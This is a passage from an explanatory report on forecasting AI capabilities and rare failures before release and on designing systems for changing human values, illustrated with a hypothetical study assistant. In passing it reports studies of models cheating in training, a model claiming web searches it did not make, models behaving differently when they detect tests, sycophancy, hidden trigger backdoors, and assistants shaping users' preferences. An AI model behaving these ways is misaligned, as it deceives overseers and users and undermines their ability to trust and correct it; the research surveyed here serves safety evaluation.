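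| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's accuracy on single tokens had improved steadily, but someone who counted only complete answers would think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

The loss also averages over every kind of text, so it could fall because a model got much better at predicting recipes and football reports, with no change in how the model responds to a student who asks for a full solution. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast accuracy on each task from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. It reports that these forecasts were 44% better than those of a standard curve across 66 tasks.

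OpenAI can track its models' loss closely but could not tell in advance which abilities would appear at a given loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step. Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

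Models with similar losses can also differ greatly. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

### Emergent abilities and random seeds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, researchers cannot predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps in ability were a "mirage" produced by the choice of measure. In the ten-token example, the jump disappears if researchers count correct tokens instead of correct answers.

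Smoother measures remove some jumps but not all, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Some tasks need a minimum structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, can solve at a given difficulty only with enough layers. A smoother measure may also be the wrong one for users, since it can give credit for nine correct steps when a student needs the correct result.

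Chance differences between training runs can also produce sudden jumps in performance as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The same split appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of measure does not explain it.

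The same researchers found a similar split in language models after resetting the last layers and training each model on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, 80 runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which never learned the answer format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned it consistently.

Developers usually train one model of each size, so they see only one of the results that training at that size could produce. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. There is a 32% chance that only the largest model learns the skill, which would look like a sudden jump. There is also a 20% chance that a model lacks the skill when a smaller one has it.

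### Forecasting scores and faults in larger models

Irregular trends are common even on ordinary tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The trend also depended on the experimental set-up. On a test of common sense, it was irregular in one study and clean in another, although the models were trained on some of the same data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

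Forecasts are easier when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues base the method in *Small-Scale Experiments* on evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. A developer can then choose the architecture that reaches a given loss most cheaply. Changing the data breaks this link between loss and ability, which is a serious limitation at the concept stage, because data are among the first things designers choose. The company could use small models to compare two network architectures, but those models would be a weaker guide to choosing between textbooks and tutor transcripts as training data.

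Post-training adds further uncertainty because it can change performance even when pretraining compute stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts the limits of attainable performance instead of the average trend.

Unwanted behaviour has no single trend either. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites a family of image-reading models in which reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Canale also measures how much work it takes to bring a fault below a fixed level, and models this cost as

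$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the computing needed for defence grows more slowly than the model. In a reanalysis of text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computing for its defence and ten times as much for its pretraining. A pilot on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters produced three more estimates of $\alpha$.

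| Fault | Exponent | Cost of correcting a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 0.89 | 8 times as much, but too uncertain to classify |

Canale also planted a hidden fault that appeared only after a trigger. Training removed it within 256 examples when the trigger was known. General safety training without the trigger failed at four of five sizes, so designers can hardly plan for correcting a fault they don't know about.

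The exponents for false answers and risky preferences may be too low for larger models, because the amount of correction needed rose more steeply towards the top of the range. Canale proves that exponents estimated from small models are too low if the total correction needed is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose one fault needs $100n^{0.5}$ units of correction and another needs $n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the model's size relative to the smallest one. The total is 101 units at $n=1$ and about 348 at $n=10$. If that growth continued, the total at $n=1{,}000$ would be about 4,100 units, but it is about 34,800. The second fault accounts for 1% of the total in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

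A remedy that works on small models may do harm in a large one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, training faulty models to agree with their own answers reduced cheating in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced cheating in none of the runs, and cheating rose by 23 points on average. The same remedy was more reliable against emergent misalignment at the larger size, reducing it in all ten runs.

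### Extrapolating from early checkpoints

Developers can avoid the change of size by extrapolating from an early stage of the same training run. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, did this by examining the change in a model's weights during reinforcement learning. For each part of the network, the change is a matrix $\Delta W$, which a standard method splits into simple parts, starting with the largest:

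$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Scaling the first part up to the strength of the whole change and adding only that to the original weights reproduced nearly all the improvement in reasoning. In many parts of the network, the direction of this first part also changed almost in a straight line as accuracy rose. Cai and colleagues fitted that line to early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and extended it. The table gives average scores on six reasoning tests for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with three versions of reinforcement learning.

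| Version | After 40% of training | Extrapolated from that point | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

The extrapolation recovered almost all the remaining improvement for DAPO, two-thirds for GRPO and about half for RLOO. This is good evidence that some results of reinforcement learning follow a direction visible early in training. However, the method expresses each checkpoint's accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy, then calculates the weights that should reach 100%. Because the final accuracy is already known, this is easier than predicting it.

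Cai and colleagues tested only reasoning, so it remains unknown from their work whether early checkpoints can also predict unwanted behaviour. In the earlier mathematical example of cheating, a straight line through the first 100 steps would predict a cheating rate of 0.2% after 2,500 steps, but by then the model cheats half the time. Researchers could test the method by extrapolating from the early checkpoints of a real run that ended in cheating and checking whether the extrapolated model cheats.

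### A one-in-a-million failure

Testing the exact model that will be released removes these problems, but rare failures can still escape. Suppose the study assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous chemistry advice in response to each query. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries contains at least one such answer is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or 1%. In 100 million queries, the expected number of dangerous answers is 100.

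A test without failures sets a rough upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 queries would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 30,000 failures in 100 million queries. The company would need about 3 million test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

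### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reduces the number of test queries by learning more from each one. It estimates the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, either by repeating the query many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. This gives more information than a single answer, which shows only whether the model failed that time. The paper then uses the ten riskiest queries to estimate how the highest risk grows with the number of queries.

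Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = Cn^{-k}$$

Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-3}$ chance. The number in the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters. The formula implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

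| Number of queries | Exponent | Estimated risk of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5% |

The researchers tested this on Claude models with generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the worst query, including some based on just 100 queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts this imprecise can't be used to count failures, but they can help a company decide whether a problem is likely to appear at all.

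A second experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

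The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from their failures would break that assumption, as would students who discover a new use for the assistant. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, which may not represent the most extreme ones. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over increases of up to a thousandfold, but a popular chatbot can receive billions of queries a day, a million times as many as a test of a few thousand.

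Each forecast also describes one fixed model, so it would go out of date if the study assistant kept learning from users' ratings.

Later methods try to estimate rare risks with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering, which pushes a model towards certain outputs, with standard statistics for rare events. If steering makes a particular harmful answer 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance that an answer will use extreme amounts of computing, and tests its method on 12 models.

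### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that forecast how often a new model would behave badly after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these answers, and the researchers later compared them with the rates in real use.

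When a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Among these faults, they were right 92% of the time on those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they were more accurate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

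The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold.

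Replays also look more like ordinary use to the model. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was close to the rate for real conversations. This matters because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

But replays contain only what people asked an earlier model, so they cannot show what users will ask once a new model can do more. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Real use varies over time, too. For a typical fault, the rate varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI had changed the models' instructions in the meantime.

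### What a designer can forecast before building

The company with the study assistant has no old conversations to replay, but it could use public ones. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The company could run such a test with an existing model before writing any code, but it should expect larger errors because school questions differ from general chats.

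Designers can calculate how often rare faults would occur. If an assistant serves 3,000 schools with 500 students each, and every student asks ten questions a week, it will answer 15 million questions a week. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers will occur about 150 times a week. The designers can decide at the concept stage, before choosing a model, whether they could accept 150 wrong hints a week, or 150 pieces of dangerous advice.

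If the company trains its own models, it can use well-tuned small models to forecast the loss of a somewhat larger one. To forecast a particular behaviour, it should measure that behaviour at several model sizes and with several seeds. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about a much larger model, or about one trained on different data.

Only a large trial can show how people adapt to the assistant and to each other, for example when teachers set harder homework or students share ways of getting full solutions. Like a small test of Facebook's new ranking, a trial with a few students in each class would miss much of this. The company would need to include whole schools, and preferably whole districts, since schools share teaching materials.

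A trial in three schools would produce 15,000 answers a week. The company would have to run it for about 20 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers. This assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout. If the company retrains it every month, each version gives only about 65,000 answers, and the chance of seeing the fault in any one version is a little under half.

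## When people's values change after the design is fixed

Even if a trial found every fault, the participants would judge those faults by their own values. Those values may change over the ten or twenty years a product stays in use, and designers have trouble imagining how. Some researchers have therefore asked how to build technology that can cope with unpredicted changes in values.

In *Design for value change* (2018), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel observed that work on designing for values had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a system. He proposed a taxonomy of such changes, which Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues set out as five types in *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023). They understand values as beliefs about what is good or desirable, such as privacy or safety.

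| Type of change | Their example | A case from the study assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | People begin to prize the ability to start a problem without AI, which nobody had needed a word for |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Noise from wind turbines made health a concern in their design | Doctors find that students lose sleep by using the assistant at night |
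| Priorities change | Car design shifted towards protecting cyclists and pedestrians as well as passengers | Parents come to care more about independent work than about speed |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy once meant mainly a room of one's own and now often means control of data | Fairness changes from equal help for everyone to more help for those who are behind |
| The requirements for a value change | The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens | A new law requires schools to delete student files after a year |

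The types overlap. Van Der Weij and colleagues point out that the car example could also count as a change in requirements, if safety had always covered everyone on the road. The distinction is still useful in practice, because the company could meet a new deletion rule with a small software change, whereas a new value might force it to reconsider what the assistant is for.

### Adaptability, flexibility and robustness

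Van de Poel's three features for dealing with value change sound alike but require different things of a design.

A technology is adaptable if someone can change its composition or configuration. The study assistant is adaptable if teachers can switch off full solutions, or if engineers can replace the measure of success without rebuilding everything else.

Flexibility in use means people can use the same product in different ways without changing it. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* gives the example of a granddaughter who at first feels uncomfortable about monitoring her grandmother through a wearable device. She later values reassurance and connection more, and uses the same device to check in often. Similarly, a teacher who no longer wants the assistant to help with homework could have students use it in class to find mistakes in worked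 solutions.

Technical robustness is the capacity to keep working despite changes in the technology, its use or its surroundings, as when the assistant copes with a new examination paper. Value robustness is the capacity to keep working and serving the relevant values even if people rank, understand or specify those values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues warn that pursuing technical robustness can reduce the other capacities, because designers may achieve it by removing settings and alternative uses.

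One recommended way to design for value robustness is to list several sets of values and choose the option with the best average score across them. Suppose a company rates three designs for a homework helper out of ten, first for parents who want homework finished quickly and then for parents who want children to work unaided. Full solutions score 9 and 2, hints alone score 3 and 9, and a hint followed by a solution on request scores 7 and 7. If the company considered only today's parents, who want speed, it would choose full solutions. If it used the average, it would choose the hint followed by a solution, which averages 7, compared with 5.5 for full solutions and 6 for hints alone.

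A design can also have a high average score but do very badly under one set of values. If there were a third group of parents, a design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would average 7, the same as one that scored 7 with every group, although the third group would find it useless. Van Der Weij and colleagues also want a design to be "good enough" under each set of values, which is a stricter test than a high average. Under both tests, the designers have to think of the right sets of values in advance, so value robustness reduces their need for foresight but doesn't remove it.

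### How a system can lose the values in its design

An ordinary product becomes outdated when people's values change. A learning system's behaviour can also change, so that it no longer reflects values people still hold. Umbrello and van de Poel argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021) that such systems may "disembody" the values their designers embedded in them.

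Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that wants a neural network to select returns for inspection without bias. The designers leave out ethnicity and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and make sure the training data are representative. If the network then keeps learning from which inspections uncover fraud, it may still come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because it arises from learning, and opaque, because examining the network may not reveal it.

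Their case is imaginary and shows only that the loss is possible. The coding agent refused fewer malicious requests after learning from ordinary software problems, which is better evidence that the loss happens.

Umbrello and van de Poel suggest having the tax system optimise for fairness as well as for detecting fraud. This would make a drift towards bias less likely, but the engineers would have to express fairness as a number, which would fix one meaning of the word. If people later came to understand fairness differently, the system would still optimise for the old meaning. Umbrello and van de Poel also want designers to keep monitoring and redesigning the system throughout its life, which would give them a chance to revise the number.

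### Technology changes the values by which people judge it

Designers may not be able to avoid this problem by asking people more thoroughly at the start. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, follow the American philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. They argue that a new technology can create situations that the old tools do not fit. People first feel that something is wrong, then try to work out what it is, and in doing so may reinterpret an old value or arrive at a new one.

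Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection, appeared in 2013. Google had thought about privacy and promised wearers control over their data. But people nearby could not tell whether a wearer was filming, and they grew suspicious on dates, in cinemas and in gym changing rooms. They began to describe privacy as being left alone in public and not having to manage how they appeared to strangers. A 2010 survey about data control would have missed these concerns, because few people had yet spent time with someone wearing a camera.

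Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three outcomes. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation only, as they mostly did with Google Glass. In value adaptation, the new interpretation spreads to other situations. Van de Poel and Kudina cite the European "right to be forgotten" of 2014, which came after old photographs and convictions had kept turning up in search results for years. In value emergence, a new value forms because the existing ones do not help, as sustainability did during the twentieth century.

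The classification is loose in places. Van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge that a British law of 1974 already let some offenders leave their convictions behind, so the right to be forgotten may be an old value in a new setting. Their account is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance. It suggests that a company should take discomfort seriously even when people cannot say what is wrong, but it does not predict which value will emerge. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) still drew on van de Poel's work in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, defining a chatbot's safety partly as the ability of its users and developers to anticipate new threats and changes in values.

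### Personal assistants in a changing society

If technology and values shape each other, an assistant that has learned a person's values may affect how those values develop. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated this at Google DeepMind. Each simulated person has a personal assistant, and three lists of numbers describe the pair's situation. $V$ stands for the person's values, $M$ for the assistant's model of those values, and $E$ for the values that would work best in the society of the moment. At each step, the assistant updates its model and the person's values change:

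$$M_{\text{next}} = M + \lambda(V - M)$$

$$V_{\text{next}} = V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V) + \text{influence of friends} + \text{noise}$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the assistant catches up with the person, and $w$ sets how fast the person learns from society. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", which they admit is an unusual use of the term. It measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its own picture of them. Because that picture is a running average of the past, the pull is always towards the person's past.

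A standard run had 1,000 pairs and lasted 10,000 steps. Each person's values consisted of 60 numbers, 40 about the whole society and 20 about a local group. People fared worse the further their values were from the best values, $E$, which drifted by 0.002 per step and in some experiments also jumped suddenly.

With steady drift and a single person, the equations have an exact solution. The person's values are the ones that would have suited society

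$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps ago. With the default $w$ of 0.05, someone without an assistant is 20 steps behind. The table also gives the time it takes to halve what remains of the gap after a sudden change, calculated from the same equations without friends or noise.

| Pull of the assistant ($\alpha$) | Assistant's learning rate ($\lambda$) | Steps behind a steady drift | Steps to halve the remaining gap after a sudden change |
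|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 28 |

A strong pull does much less harm if the assistant learns quickly, because its picture of the person is more up to date. In the full simulations too, recovery from a sudden change took much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

People in the simulation keep using an assistant that holds them back. They stop only if its model of their values differs from their actual values, and under steady drift that difference does not depend on $\alpha$. With the default settings, they use the assistant more than 99% of the time, whether they are 40 or 120 steps behind society. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters its users would hide the difference, making the trap harder to escape.

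In one experiment, a weakly influenced population and a strongly influenced one went through an extreme change and were followed for another 120 steps. The weakly influenced population recovered quickly, while the other stayed far from the new best values. The equations imply that the strongly influenced population would eventually have recovered if society had then stopped changing, so the experiment shows a long delay rather than a permanent failure to recover.

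The delay can spread to society if institutions respond to what people currently value. Suppose institutions move towards the average person's values as fast as people learn from society. If nobody has an assistant, society then changes at half the speed that outside events would otherwise produce. It changes at a third of that speed with the default assistant, and at a seventh with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

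Tomašev and colleagues prove that, with steady drift, any increase in $\alpha$ makes a person worse off. This is less surprising given that the simulated assistant has information only about the person's past. A real assistant could be the first to tell a student about a new examination rule. In the model, every move towards $E$ also counts as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that society may change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that an assistant tied to older values might then protect people.

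The proposed remedy has the same difficulty. The assistant would weaken its pull and learn faster whenever the person fell behind society. To do this, it would have to know which values suit society best, but real developers could only estimate those values from indirect signals.

### An AI that repeats its users' beliefs

A shared AI can also keep a whole population believing an early mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which $n$ people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. The AI gives each person's belief a weight $a$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight $b$, where a weight of 1 means trusting that belief as much as one's own.

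People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own belief, so they count that belief twice. The AI then learns the more confident version, and the process repeats. Each cycle multiplies the weight of old evidence by $nab$. If $nab$ is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence gains weight faster than new measurements arrive, so the first few measurements dominate permanently and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, $nab$ reaches 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both only 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger crowd, which would keep $nab$ from growing in proportion to the number of users.

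They then replaced the equations with 100 agents running on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the agents were told how far to trust the authority and received no new facts, so the result is better evidence about the set-up than about people.

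In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Over about a year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

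This is weak evidence for the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed on those dates. People may also ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Even if beliefs have become less varied, those that remain could be true.

### Skill and reliance on either side of a threshold

Reliance on AI can also change what people are able to do. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner with skill $s$ who hands a share $p$ of tasks to an AI with skill $c$. All three lie between 0 and 1. The rates at which skill and delegation change are

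$$\dot{s} = s(1-s)\left[(1-p)(1-s) - d\,p\,s\right]$$

$$\dot{p} = k\,p(1-p)\left[(1-s)^2 - (1-c)^2\right]$$

The learner's skill rises with practice and decays at a rate set by $d$ when they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's average squared error is smaller than their own, and $k$ sets how quickly they adjust.

If a teacher fixed the share of delegated tasks at 30%, with $d = 2$, every student would end with a skill of 0.54, regardless of where they started. When students choose the share, each one either stops delegating and reaches full skill or delegates everything and loses all skill. For a student who starts with skill 0.5 and uses an AI of skill 0.5, the threshold between these outcomes is an initial delegated share of one-third. Such a student would reach full skill after starting at 32% but lose all skill after starting at 35%.

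A more skilled AI lowers the share of work that a student can delegate at first without becoming completely dependent. A student with skill 0.5 who starts by delegating 20% of the work reaches full skill if the AI's skill is also 0.5. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit for that student is at most 11%, so starting at 20% leads to complete dependence.

The loss is hard to notice at first because results improve. If a student with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, the average squared error falls immediately from 0.36 to about 0.33. It settles at 0.25 once the AI does everything, whereas without the AI it would eventually have fallen to zero.

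That comparison makes practice look better than it is, since few students reach perfection by practising. Huang and Vishnoi found the same two long-run outcomes when learners could also learn from the AI's work, but they describe their model as qualitative and not yet fitted to real learners. It tracks skill and not values, though the two are probably connected. A student who can no longer start a problem alone has a good reason to prefer full solutions, and the company could easily mistake that dependence for a change in what students value.

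### What simulations can show without real populations

These models show that certain outcomes follow from certain assumptions, which is useful when the outcomes are unexpected. For example, few people would guess that a more capable AI could turn a harmless habit into a harmful one. The models also help researchers decide what to measure, such as how quickly an assistant's picture of its user goes out of date compared with how strongly the assistant influences that user.

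Simulations cannot show how often any of this happens. Nobody knows whether $nab$ is above or below 1 for a popular chatbot, or where the threshold for delegation lies in a real classroom. Running a simulation 10,000 times does not help, because every run uses the same assumptions about how people respond. Tomašev and colleagues accept that simulations cannot replace studies of real use, and they expect their model mainly to narrow down what more resource-intensive simulations should examine.

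Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials. Chatbot companies could run these most easily, but outsiders could also run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some participants. The company behind the study assistant could let it update its picture of some students every week and of others only once a year, then survey both groups each term. If views changed more slowly in the group with yearly updates, that would be the first direct evidence of the backward pull.

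### Should a system keep its values or follow its users?

The case against a system that never updates runs as follows:

1. What people value in a system changes during its life.
2. A system that never updates goes on serving the values it started with.
3. Some of the changes in people's values are improvements.
4. Such a system will therefore end up serving values that people were right to give up, and may slow others in giving them up.

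The history of sustainability and privacy strongly supports the claim that values change. The claim that a frozen system must serve its original values is less certain, because a frozen language model can still follow a new instruction to give hints. The argument applies best to values that no user or operator can override. A defender of fixed values can also reply that some changes are for the worse, and that a system that resists all change will resist those too. The evidence that such systems slow changes in people's values has so far come from simulations.

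The opposing case concerns a system that follows its users:

1. The system treats what its users currently want as its target.
2. Its answers influence what they want.
3. Training that rewards satisfaction favours influence that makes people easier to satisfy.
4. The system may therefore satisfy preferences that it helped to create, so the users' satisfaction does not show that it has served them well.

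There is good experimental evidence that AI can influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Such influence is not always a problem, since many people would welcome this effect, and a good tutor has to change its students in some way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can favour unwelcome influence. In the paper's example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates the first exposure, rating it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the total is positive by the third step.

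Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but it would not prevent all harmful influence. A misleading headline gets a click immediately but reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Freezing the man's original preferences doesn't keep the system neutral either. If he already believed in conspiracies when the developers recorded what he wanted, the system would keep him a believer, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to become a poet. A system built to serve that ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates, and keeps him in it.

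They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and find a serious fault in each.

| Preferences that count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences or lead to a life the person hates |
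| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them |
| Those at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often permits the system to do nothing |
| Those of the present, with no planning ahead | Limits what the system can do and still allows clickbait |
| One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
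| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule as a cautious way to allow good influence. A study assistant could satisfy the rule by correcting an arithmetic slip, if students would welcome the correction whatever they came to want. It would probably fail when it had to choose between giving a hint and giving a full solution, because a hurried student and an ambitious one would disagree about which was better.

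### Who may judge whether a change is legitimate

People may disagree with their earlier selves, so making the person concerned the judge doesn't settle which values to follow. Suppose someone asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for fast food, and later tells it to ignore that rule. The assistant must either override her current wishes or break its promise to her earlier self. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of past, present and future selves together, which avoids giving one self all the authority but still requires someone to set the weights.

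Mathematics alone cannot settle whether an influence on someone's values is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe both an influence most people would condemn and one they would approve of. Turning someone into a conspiracy theorist and helping someone acquire a demanding taste may both begin with discomfort and end with satisfaction. Telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about, including whether the system deceived the person and whether they could have refused.

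Comparing users with similar people who did not use the system would help show whether it caused the change, but not whether the change was good. Van de Poel and Kudina would leave that judgement to shared inquiry, in which people try out a value and see whether it resolves the problem that troubled them. The advantage is that no single company or user decides. But if everyone who takes part consults the same assistant, the assistant influences their judgements too, and their agreement may be another product of the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe.

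Some judges also have more at stake than others. If students came to prefer full solutions, the study assistant's maker would have a commercial reason to call this progress, so it should not decide alone. Students can reasonably decide how the assistant speaks to them, while teachers are better placed to judge whether students are still learning. The company's original planning document sets out who has authority over retraining, features and files, but not who may change the assistant's purpose.

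## Planning for later change before release

The powers the planning document gives engineers, teachers and students will be of little use if nobody notices a problem, or if the engineers have no earlier version to return to. The company therefore has to plan for correction before release, while its decisions are still easy to change.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge's solution to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake has only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply.

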